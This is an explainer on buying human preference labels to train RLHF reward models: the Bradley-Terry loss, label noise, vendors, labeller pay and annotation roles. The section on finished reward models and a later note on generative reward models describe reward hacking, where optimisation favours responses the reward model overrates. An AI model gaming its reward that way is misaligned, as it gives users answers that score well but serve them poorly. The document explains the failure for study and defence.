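# Buying Human Preference Labels for Reward Models

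## What is a preference label, and how does a reward model learn from it?

A preference label is one person's recorded judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The prompt is what a user typed, and the responses come from one or more large language models. Developers use many thousands of these labels to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any response a numerical score. They then use the scores to train the model the public uses, or to pick among its outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

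Developers work from comparisons because nobody has managed to write a formula for a good answer. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert explains the intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. He also reports that professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular language models. Developers who buy this data can choose who judges each comparison. Whether it is worth paying a doctor to judge a medical comparison, or a programmer to judge a coding one, depends on how a mistaken label affects the reward model in training.

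### From prompt to label

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asks who the South African president is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a current source. The labeller prefers GPT-4's answer, and the record consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the other response. A labeller who didn't know who held the office might have chosen the short, confident answer, and the record would have shown no sign of the error.

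*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI ran the same steps at scale for InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions in a test interface. The team removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one customer and filtered personal information out of the training set. Contractors then ranked the models' responses to about 33,000 prompts. They worked from written instructions, tried to infer what the user had wanted, and skipped prompts where the task was very unclear.

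Labellers answer on different scales. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale, which Anthropic used in its early work, where the even number of points rules out ties. Anthropic and some other developers reduced the scale to a binary signal before training, so the training examples did not record how certain the labeller was.

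The label is also relative. Engineers call the two responses "chosen" and "rejected", but Lambert points out that the chosen one only has to be better than the other. A model can still learn from the pair even if both responses are wrong or both are right.

### From label to training step

Engineers usually build the reward model from an existing language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The model takes a prompt and one response as input, and the number it outputs is the reward, r. For the South African question, the model scores the Ramaphosa answer (A) and the Zuma answer (B) separately, which gives r_A and r_B.

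Nobody has ever observed a reward, though. The data contain only choices, so training needs a rule that connects the two, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. The difference is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller will choose A.

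Training then adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For one comparison the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

and the training run minimises its average over all comparisons. Suppose the untrained model happens to score the Zuma answer 0.5 higher. It then gives the recorded label a probability of only 38%, and the loss is 0.97. The training step raises r_A relative to r_B. Once the Ramaphosa answer is ahead by 2.2, the label has a probability of 90% and the loss has dropped to about 0.11.

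The strength of each push on the gap equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the label, and this has a consequence for anyone who worries about bad labels. At a gap of 2.2, a label that agrees with the model pushes with a strength of 0.10, while a label that contradicts it pushes the other way with a strength of 0.90. One dissenting label in ten therefore cancels the other nine, and training settles at the gap that matches the share of labels on each side. (Few real comparisons get ten labels. The reward model pools its evidence over comparisons that resemble each other, but the arithmetic of the pull is the same.)

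The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every score would not change its result. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the answers their labellers had written averaged zero.

### Why one ranking yields many pairs

A labeller who has already read a prompt can rank several responses in little more time than it takes to compare two. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of K responses gives a preference for each of the K(K − 1)/2 possible pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

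All 36 pairs come from one person's reading of one prompt, so they are not separate opinions. When the OpenAI team shuffled all pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass, which means it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones. Each response appeared in as many as K − 1 separate updates. To fix this, the team processed all the pairs from a prompt together in one step and divided the loss by the number of pairs. This also saved computation, because the model had to score each response only once.

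The number of pairs in a dataset therefore overstates how much independent judgement a buyer is getting. A single misreading can also produce many wrong pairs, such as eight when a labeller ranks the best of nine responses last.

### What the finished reward model does

Reward models are mainly used for reinforcement learning. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation) changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Developers can also use best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, samples N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. An alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the Bradley-Terry formula to train the language model directly on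 the preference labels, without a separate reward model.

In the first two uses, the reward model's errors matter more than their frequency suggests. Liu and colleagues explain that optimisation favours the responses that score highest, including those the reward model overrates. Some of these may be of a kind that was rare in the labelled data. The result can be repetitive or long-winded answers that score well but that people dislike, a failure known as reward hacking. A reward model that predicts held-out labels well can still fail this way.

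### Labellers who differ in reliability

The formula so far treats all labellers as interchangeable. A common extension gives each of them a reliability parameter, β:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

If response A is better than response B by a reward gap of 1, a labeller with β = 2 chooses A 88% of the time, and a labeller with β = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. At β = 0 the labeller chooses at random, and as β increases, the probability of choosing the better response approaches 100%. If a developer mixes equal numbers of labels from the first two labellers without recording who made each one, the combined labels favour A 75% of the time.

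Under this model, people make mistakes mostly on close calls. When the gap grows to 5, even the weaker labeller is right 92% of the time. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, a theoretical paper from 2024, uses the same curve to simulate human labelling and cites psychological research on cognitive bottlenecks to support it.

The labels identify only the product of β and the reward gap, so a workforce in which everyone has β = 0.5 looks the same as an average workforce, with β = 1, judging responses that are half as far apart. The data can still show that one labeller is more reliable than another. Liu and colleagues also object that a single β per person may be too crude, because the same labeller can be highly reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others. If they are right, each labeller needs a separate β for each type of prompt, and a buyer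 has a reason to care which labeller gets which comparison.

### What random flips do

Some errors have nothing to do with how close the responses are. A labeller clicks the wrong button, or stops reading. The simplest model of such errors reverses a random share ε of all labels. If p is the probability that an error-free label favours A, the probability that the recorded label does so is

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

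The first term counts the labels for A that stay unchanged, and the second counts the labels for B that are flipped to A. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) writes the same relation with a weight w = 1 − ε and lets w vary between comparisons. At w = ½ a label carries no information, and below ½ it is evidence for the opposite choice.

With p = 0.90 and a flip rate of ε = 0.20, the recorded share falls to 0.74. The reward model fits this recorded share, so it learns a reward gap of log(0.74/0.26), about 1.05, instead of the roughly 2.2 it would learn from error-free labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real labelling noise between 5% and 20%, so a flip rate of 20% is high but plausible.

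The shrinkage is uneven, as the same calculation for three gaps makes plain.

| True reward gap | Labels for the better response, no flips | With 20% flipped | Gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 5.0 | 99% | 80% | 1.36 |

However good the better response is, it cannot receive more than 80% of the labels, so the learned gap cannot exceed 1.39. Flips therefore shrink large gaps the most, and a reward model trained on such labels has trouble separating a decent answer from an excellent one. A low β instead scales every gap by the same factor.

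If the flips are random and ε is below one half, the better response still gets the majority of the labels. With enough labels the reward model ranks the pair correctly, though the buyer needs more of them than it would without flips. Lambert also lists errors that aren't random, including favouring longer answers or certain formatting and judging a whole response by its opening sentence. When many labellers share such a habit, their labels lean the same way, and buying more of them reinforces the error in the reward model.

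### Preference labels beside other rewards in 2026

Human preference labels are no longer the only source of reward. For mathematics and code, a program can often check an answer against a known solution or run code against tests, and the reward is 1 or 0. Liu and colleagues regard these checkable rewards as a complement to RLHF, since they apply only where an answer can be verified and leave out helpfulness, tone and style. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that even in mathematics and code, checking correctness does not settle what else to reward, such as the length of an answer, or how much to reward it.

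Rubrics extend the idea to open-ended tasks. A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good response to a given prompt, and Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, express the reward as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, c_k a criterion, w_k its weight and s the score on that criterion. A rubric for the South African question might give three points for naming the sitting president and one for warning that the information may be out of date. The Ramaphosa answer would score 4 and the Zuma answer 0. Unlike a bare reward score, the rubric shows why each answer got its score. But a judge, usually a language model, has to apply the criteria, and its mistakes carry over into the reward.

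A language model can also choose between two responses in place of a human labeller. This AI feedback costs far less than human labelling, and Liu and colleagues cite results in which it matches human labels on summarisation and dialogue. But it carries the AI labeller's biases into the reward, so many systems keep some human supervision.

Developers differ in how much they still rely on human preference labels. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that it has dropped conventional reward models, which output a single number. It uses rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the language model itself is trained to judge responses using rubrics. The company says this works better with only a minimal set of human annotations, though this is its account of its own system. NVIDIA still uses human comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025)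 and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) both describe an RLHF stage that draws on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference data, and on votes from the public comparison site Arena.

NVIDIA now uses a generative reward model, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several recent papers which found that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones and lower the risk of reward hacking. Training still compares the model's predicted ranking with a recorded one, so a wrong label still trains the model towards the wrong ranking, even if the exact shrinkage in the table above no longer applies.

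Combining different kinds of reward is also common. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores, general quality scores and code-based checks into one reward. The stated reason is that preference-based models apply broadly but can be opaque, while code-based checks are reliable but only work on answers that a program can verify. According to Lambert, outsiders don't know how much of the preference data behind the newest commercial models still comes from people rather than AI labellers.

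## Who supplies preference labels, and what do developers pay for?

Developers get human preference labels from five main sources: their own staff, contractors they hire directly, managed labelling companies, open crowd platforms, and networks that recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists. To match labellers to comparisons, a developer has to be able to tell one labeller from another, which is much easier with some of these sources than with others.

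| Route | Who recruits | Who trains | Who checks the labels | What the developer can see of one labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | Developer | Developer | Developer | Name, background and every label |
| Directly hired contractors | Developer, often through a freelance marketplace | Developer | Developer | Test results, every label, questions asked |
| Managed labelling company | Company | Company, from the developer's instructions | Company, with spot checks by the developer | Whatever the contract provides, sometimes nothing |
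| Open crowd platform | Workers pick the task themselves | Developer, through written instructions | Developer | An account number and a record of past work |
| Specialist network | Network | Network's project leads | Network's reviewers | Stated qualifications, and more if the contract provides it |

A project may mix several of these usual arrangements. Developers also collect some labels from users for free. Lambert's examples are ChatGPT, which shows a user two answers side by side, and the image generator Midjourney, which offers several pictures and records the one the user picks. These users know what they wanted, but the developer may not know whether they could spot a factual mistake.

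### OpenAI's early labelling workforces

In 2019 OpenAI bought labels from Scale AI, a managed labelling company, and could see very little of the people who made them. OpenAI used the labels in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) to train language models to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles and Reddit posts. Its software sent Scale a prompt with four responses and got back a number from 0 to 3, the position of the best one. The researchers explained the task with short instructions and about 100 example comparisons.

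Scale did the recruiting, the training and most of the checking. It first taught the task to a few trusted labellers and collected comparisons on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these into the freelancers' work as gold questions, which are comparisons with an answer fixed in advance. Software continually estimated how well each freelancer did and varied the number of gold questions, depending in part on the estimated likelihood that the freelancer could handle a given category. Freelancers who did badly lost the work. Scale therefore had something close to a table of each labeller's skill in each category, while OpenAI's interface returned only the choices.

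Scale's labellers agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with each other. In a sample checked afterwards, two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, while a researcher and a Scale labeller did so 38% of the time. Random choice would give 25%. For cheerful story continuations, the figures were 62% and 44%. Ziegler and colleagues believed that data quality was the main limit on their results.

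For InstructGPT, OpenAI selected and trained the labelers itself. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, some through the freelance marketplace Upwork and others through Scale. The researchers ran an onboarding process, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. They knew only part of the team's background because only 19 people replied to their voluntary, anonymous survey.

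### From specification to rework

A developer first has to find a vendor who will take the order. Lambert reports that vendors have struggled to organise enough people to meet demand and that they favour customers with large budgets or well-known names. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer. Their default terms often forbid the buyer from openly releasing what results from the purchase.

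Buyer and vendor then agree on the instructions, which define what counts as a correct label. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor who followed both sets of instructions could therefore give the same pair of responses opposite labels. For borderline cases in the evaluations, OpenAI told contractors to choose the response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. It also rewrote passages that proved confusing, so labels from different months may follow different rules.

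The screening test comes next. OpenAI's had four parts:

- Candidates flagged sensitive material in prompts and responses.
- They ranked several responses to real prompts.
- They wrote answers to a few delicate prompts.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its researchers' labels on the flagging and ranking. The researchers also graded the written answers out of 7 and looked for an average of about 6. These cut-offs were soft, and the final choice was subjective. No part of the test was designed to measure knowledge of a field such as medicine or programming.

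OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the test. Members of this group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team, so there is no sign that the screening produced more consistent labels. This doesn't show that the screening failed, because the test was meant to find people who would notice harmful content, and two labellers can agree and both be wrong.

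After screening, the vendor delivers labels in batches. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, data arrives weekly for six weeks. The first weeks are a pilot in which buyer and vendor sort out misunderstandings, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of these labels than of later ones. By week four or five, the new data should be visibly improving the model. Meta went through 14 such batches for Llama 2, its 2023 model.

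Label orders are hard to time because the most useful labels are for responses from the model the developer is currently training, or a close relative. Models differ in how they write, so labels on an old model's responses become less useful. Yet vendors book people weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and code. A buyer whose model is late can't easily postpone the order, and may have to accept labels on an older model's responses.

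Checking labels also takes time, and the 2019 project left too little for it. OpenAI was retraining its reward model while the language model learned, so Scale had to return labels quickly. By the time the gold questions exposed a poor labeller, some of that person's labels could already have been used to train the reward model. Drops in quality often became apparent only after a training run had ended. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting a whole batch of labels before training on it, which would allow slower and simpler checks.

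They also found that the form of the question affects how easily a buyer can catch careless work. An earlier version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Many scores clustered on a few values, such as 7 and 8, and a labeller could get past the filter with a simple strategy.

Labellers sometimes notice a problem before the developer does, but they need a way to report it. During one overnight run in 2019, a programming error reversed the reward, so the model learned to write sexually explicit text, which labellers had instructions to rate very low. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop the process, much as workers on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord.

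Buyers and vendors can end up in disputes over rejected labels and rework. According to Lambert, some vendors delivered what they had contracted for only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. He also thinks developers have likely spent millions of dollars on labels that never went into a final model. It helps if the contract states which labels the buyer may reject and who pays to replace them.

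### What is known of recent purchases

Lambert calls human data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with all its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. The largest recent public sets of human preferences released for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. NVIDIA used two vendors for HelpSteer3.

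Some public information about commercial purchases comes from journalists and the workers who spoke to them. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* describes a Meta project called Musen at Mercor, a specialist network in San Francisco. Two people who worked on Musen said it had more than 5,000 workers at its peak. Mercor called the information "inaccurate" but declined to say which details it disputed. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's main customers. Neither report makes clear how much of the work was preference labeling.

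### What labellers earn

Most of the available hourly rates come from Mercor, a company with an interest in attracting both workers and customers. Many of them appear in Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on what doctors and lawyers earn training AI, and others appear in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

| Work | Pay per hour | Who states it |
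|---|---|---|
| AI trainers, industry average | $31 | Mercor, from Glassdoor, ZipRecruiter and Indeed data |
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Mercor, reported by Dagens PS |
| Licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance | $75–200 | Mercor, reported by Dagens PS |
| Doctors | $110–250 | Mercor's adverts |
| Finance specialists | $60–180 | Mercor's adverts |
| Lawyers | $60–150 | Mercor's adverts |
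| Poets | up to $150 | Mint, on work at Mercor |
| Video editor | up to $45 | Mint, on one woman's job at Mercor |
| Mercor's average | $111 | Mercor's website |

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, has given a higher average of about $125. Some workers' accounts fit the advertised ranges. An Italian lawyer said his legal assignments start at around $80 an hour, and a doctor said he earns about as much per hour as he does in medicine. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found a company recruiting Swedish-speaking data labellers by promising €26 an hour or more, but workers on LinkedIn reported pay as low as €3. Dagens PS relays all of these accounts.

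Developers pay more than labellers earn. According to 茄子, Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. If that share applied evenly, an hour of work at the average pay of $111 would cost the developer about $166.

### How much of the money buys preference labels

Estimates for the whole market are much larger than spending on preference labels alone. In February 2026, Gold's CNN report *This doctor is training AI to do her job* quoted an estimate of at least $17 billion for the business of having experts grade AI responses and teach models to improve. The estimate came from Dimitri Zabelin, an analyst at the data company PitchBook.

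Much of this money buys rubrics and difficult test problems. Gold explains that experts at Mercor write a rubric after consulting others in their field, then grade a model's responses against it. Dagens PS describes specialists who invent clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems that the model will get wrong, then correct its answers. Rubrics and corrected answers can train a model without anyone choosing between two responses.

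*You Could Be Next*, an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers, explains why developers moved in this direction (凤凰网 carries a Chinese translation, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026). Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. They improved faster at programming, where a computer can test the result, so AI companies paid professionals to write rubrics for fields such as finance and advertising. The workers also described writing model answers, explaining their reasoning step by step and inventing the files of fictional companies. One project was closer to preference labelling: workers judged a chatbot's conversations with users for tone and for how well it followed instructions.

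According to 茄子, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports that in November Foody claimed $3 billion in gross annualised revenue. That figure is twelve times the latest month's sales, which he gave as $250 million, and it includes the money that goes to contractors. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) describes the business as evaluation and post-training, the stage of training that includes RLHF, but gives no separate figure for preference labels.

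Foody also claims a network of more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Dagens PS had earlier relayed his figure of more than 100,000. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, puts the number working at any one time at 30,000 contractors, who together earn more than $4 million a day. That is about $930 a week each, or some eight hours at Mercor's average rate. A buyer who needs, say, 200 cardiologists in March cannot tell from either the five million or the 30,000 whether Mercor can find them. Dagens PS also quotes Foody as saying that demand from AI laboratories is three to four times what Mercor can supply.

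### What a usable label costs

Developers also pay for labels they can't use. Suppose a generalist's label costs $5 and a specialist's costs $30. These prices are illustrative, but roughly consistent with the hourly rates above. If every vendor kept a third of the price, $5 would cover about six and a half minutes of work at the industry average of $31 an hour, and $30 would cover about eleven minutes at Mercor's $111 an hour.

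A developer orders 1,000 labels. Gold questions take up 10% of the work, which leaves 900 labels on new comparisons. The developer's checks lead it to discard 20% of these, or 180, and 720 remain:

cost per usable label = price ÷ (0.9 × 0.8) = price ÷ 0.72

A usable generalist label then costs $6.94 and a usable specialist label $41.67. A budget of $500,000 yields 72,000 of the first or 12,000 of the second. ("Usable" means only that the label passed the checks. It may still be wrong.)

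The result depends on the contract and on how many labels the developer collects for each comparison. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their comparisons to five labellers each to measure agreement, which raised the average to 1.2 labels per comparison.

| Arrangement | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one label | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| Usable label, buyer pays for discarded work | $6.94 | $41.67 |
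| Usable label, vendor replaces discarded work at its own cost | $5.56 | $33.33 |
| Usable comparison, buyer pays for discards and 5% go to five labellers | $8.33 | $50.00 |

The specialist costs six times as much in every row because both groups have the same discard rate. If the developer discarded 40% of the generalists' work and only 5% of the specialists', the figures would be $9.26 and $35.09. The specialist would then cost less than four times as much, which a buyer comparing only quoted prices would miss.

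Developers also pay to find good labellers. The label counts reported for the 2019 project exclude quality-control questions and the discarded work of people who failed them. Ziegler and colleagues note that for a short training run, this uncounted work can easily exceed the labels the run needs, though a buyer can spread the expense over several tasks by keeping reliable labellers.

### Working conditions that affect the labels

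Sudden cancellations make it harder to keep those people. Mercor told contractors on Meta's Musen project that it was over, citing "project scope changes", soon after they had heard it would run until the end of the year. Business Insider reports that some said they were then offered similar work for lower pay. In an older case, Scale AI dropped more than 1,000 contractors in one day, according to Ettinger's *AI firm fires 1,000 contractors*. A Scale spokesperson attributed the decision to a "shift in business strategy" and said it affected only project-based workers. A consultant for the Russian company Yandex told Bianet, a Turkish news site, that his team of 30 learned by email that their project was over, after he had spent two years on it. A buyer who later needs the same skills has to find and test new people.

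Time limits affect the labels more directly. A communications specialist told Bianet that the client on her project sharply cut the time for each task and that she got no pay for tasks that ran over. Under such rules, a labeller who runs over time checking a doubtful fact loses the pay for that task. The workforce tripled at about the same time, and workers claimed new tasks within seconds. She billed three hours in her last two weeks, down from twenty hours a week. These are individual accounts, though, and none measures how much accuracy fell.

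In one case from the 凤凰网 investigation, time pressure clearly changed what the buyer received. A retail specialist had to write requests that a model would fail, and her time limit fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to make her requests harder. She then asked another chatbot whether the result looked AI-generated and, if so, to make it sound more human. She was writing test problems, but a labeller could just as easily ask a chatbot which of two responses is better, and the buyer would then pay a specialist's rate for the chatbot's judgement.

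All the data companies in the investigation strictly forbid contractors from using AI to do their work. The companies say they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to catch people who use AI. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint the same and confirmed that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI.

It is often unclear how these networks choose people. Applicants to Mercor and similar platforms speak to an AI interviewer, which, according to Bianet, assesses their pace and enunciation as well as their answers. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. On Reddit, people with doctorates and experience of AI work complained that they could see no pattern in who got through. Others described unpaid tests and interviews that led to no work, Dagens PS reports. By contrast, OpenAI tested candidates for InstructGPT by having them rank real responses and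 comparing their rankings with researchers'. Buyers still have to find out whether the people a network accepts can judge a comparison, because a low acceptance rate shows only that it rejects many applicants.

Labellers' fear of losing work can also distort the records that managers rely on. Chris, a television writer who worked for Mercor, said in a 凤凰网 article that colleagues who mentioned running over the time limit were sometimes gone the next day. He began to switch off the tracking software while he read the instructions and whenever he passed the limit, and finished the work unpaid. His recorded times were therefore too short, and a manager who used them to set the next limit would have set it too low.

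## When is a preference label wrong, and how is the error measured?

A preference label is right or wrong only by some standard, and developers often leave theirs unstated. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a common blood pressure drug. Response A contains a warning that regular use can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys. Response B contains only advice to ask a pharmacist. A nurse working as a labeller chooses A. If the developer instructed labellers to put referral to a professional first on every question about medicines, her label is an error. If the developer hired her for her medical knowledge, the same label is probably right. If the developer wants to know which answer the public would rather read, her label is one person's preference, to be counted with others.

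### Three roles for a labeller

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, traces the difference to the reason a developer has for listening to labellers at all.

In the role Coyne calls extension, labellers stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. They should answer as the designers would, and a designer who disagrees with a label can overrule it. In the evidence role, labellers know something the designers don't, so it would be irrational to ignore them. Their evidence may concern a fact, such as a drug interaction, or what a community believes or likes. In the authority role, the labels count because of who made them. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature, a random and representative sample of the public whose verdict binds the developer even when the developer thinks it is mistaken. A single labeller doesn't have this authority, and a group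 has it only if the developer has agreed to be bound.

| Role | Whom to hire | When a label is wrong | What disagreement between labellers suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | The developer would have chosen differently | Error |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | The facts are otherwise | Error by at least one of them |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | It misreports those views | Varied views, which the developer wants to measure |
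| Authority | A random, representative sample | It falls outside any reasonable reading of the question | Varied views, which a vote can settle |

InstructGPT is Coyne's clearest case of extension, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic, by contrast, let its crowdworkers in 2022 interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this approach as evidence. A worker who found a blunt answer more helpful than a polite one would have made an error under InstructGPT if the researchers disagreed, but not under Anthropic's rules. Authority is rarer, and Coyne's main example is "jury learning", a 2022 proposal in which the person using a classifier decides which groups of labellers should determine its output,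 and in what proportions.

Many projects mix labellers' roles without meaning to. OpenAI asked its contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't specify whether to apply the company's idea of harm, their own or the public's. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why labellers often agree so little. Mixing roles can also defeat a project's purpose, as when a developer recruits a cross-section of the public and then drops the people who disagree with its staff.

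Some combinations do work. A developer who only wants factually accurate labels should hire people who know the subject, although they are still carrying out the developer's wishes. Coyne mainly advises splitting a judgement into separate questions and deciding the labellers' role for each. In the ibuprofen case, a pharmacist could check the claim about kidneys, a trained contractor could check the referral policy, and a sample of patients could report which answer they would rather receive.

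### Mistakes, close calls and differences in taste

Labellers who all know the standard still disagree for reasons other than error. InstructGPT's screened contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, a rate that three very different workforces would produce.

| Workforce | Two labellers agree | One labeller repeats a choice later | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes: one response is always better, and each labeller independently finds it 84% of the time | 73% | 73% | 16% |
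| Close calls: everyone sees the better response in 46% of comparisons, and in the rest the two are equally good and people pick at random | 73% | 73% | None |
| Differences in taste: 84% of labellers always choose the detailed answer, and 16% always the short one | 73% | 100% | None, or 16% if the developer wants detail |

If labellers are making mistakes, the developer should hire better ones or train the ones it has. If they disagree because the two responses are about equally good, better labellers would make no difference, and the money would be better spent on comparisons where one response is clearly better. If they disagree because their tastes differ, the developer has to decide whose taste the model should serve.

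Asking the same people to judge a comparison again identifies differences in taste, because people with settled tastes give the same answer each time. To tell mistakes from close calls, a developer needs several labels for each comparison. With five labels each, 18% of comparisons would split three to two in the workforce whose disagreements come from mistakes, and 34% in the one whose disagreements come from close calls. The few comparisons that a developer sends to five people are well suited to this check.

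Real workforces combine all three. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from survey research and psychological testing to separate the parts. They write the error in the label that person i gives to item j on occasion t as

ε_ijt = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here β_j is the difficulty of the item, ρ_i is the labeller's lasting tendency (too little medical knowledge, for example), and σ_ijt covers passing influences such as tiredness. To allow for taste, the model replaces the single true answer μ_j with a personal one, μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij. The added term δ_ij is a stable difference in how this labeller reads this item, not an error.

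One test of the model used labels for language inference, where people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four labellers had judged 500 items and explained each answer. Two months later they reviewed the pooled answers and explanations without knowing who had written them. A label could therefore count as wrong if it differed from the consensus or if the labeller who gave it later rejected it.

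Whether errors vary more between items or between people depends on which of the two standards is used. When errors were measured against the consensus, they varied much more between items than between people, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's log-odds scale. The fitted model implies an error rate of about 6% on clear items and 35% on ambiguous ones. When errors were measured against each labeller's own later view, the standard deviation between items fell to 0.05 and the one between people rose to 1.19. Part of the effect of ambiguity results from the method, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. Four people are also too few to say much about labellers in general, and none of them was judging preferences.

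### When people contradict themselves

The simplest way to check a label against the labeller's own view is to ask the labeller again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT and chose the response they would rather receive. One response in each pair drew on stored details of the participant's life. Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

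If each person had a settled answer to every comparison and made errors independently from one judgement to the next, 68% agreement would imply that a single judgement was right 80% of the time. These people were judging answers to their own questions, so a developer could hardly have found anyone better placed to judge them.

People seemed more likely to stick with a strong preference than a weak one. They kept to the same side in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called one response much better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. But the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 22 points, even before accounting for the answers all coming from just ten people. A move from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as a change, although many would call it a small one. The researchers later tested their reward model only on the strong preferences.

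Asking a labeller the same question again can reveal unstable labels. But a labeller who has misread the instructions will repeat the error, and one who remembers the first answer may repeat it to seem consistent.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. They looked for accidental repeats in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. Both datasets contain scores from 0 to 100 rather than choices between two responses.

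A small language model converted each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings had similar lists. The researchers then looked for pairs of prompts that the same person had scored and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair's scores inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in people's own scores.

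| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of scores by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median person | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference, all pairs | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The figures in the PRISM column are hard to reconcile with each other. If four-fifths of the pairs were less than 15 points apart, the remaining fifth would have to differ by almost 60 points on average to bring the overall average up to 23.7. Yet the 44 inconsistent pairs that the researchers studied most closely differed by 35 points.

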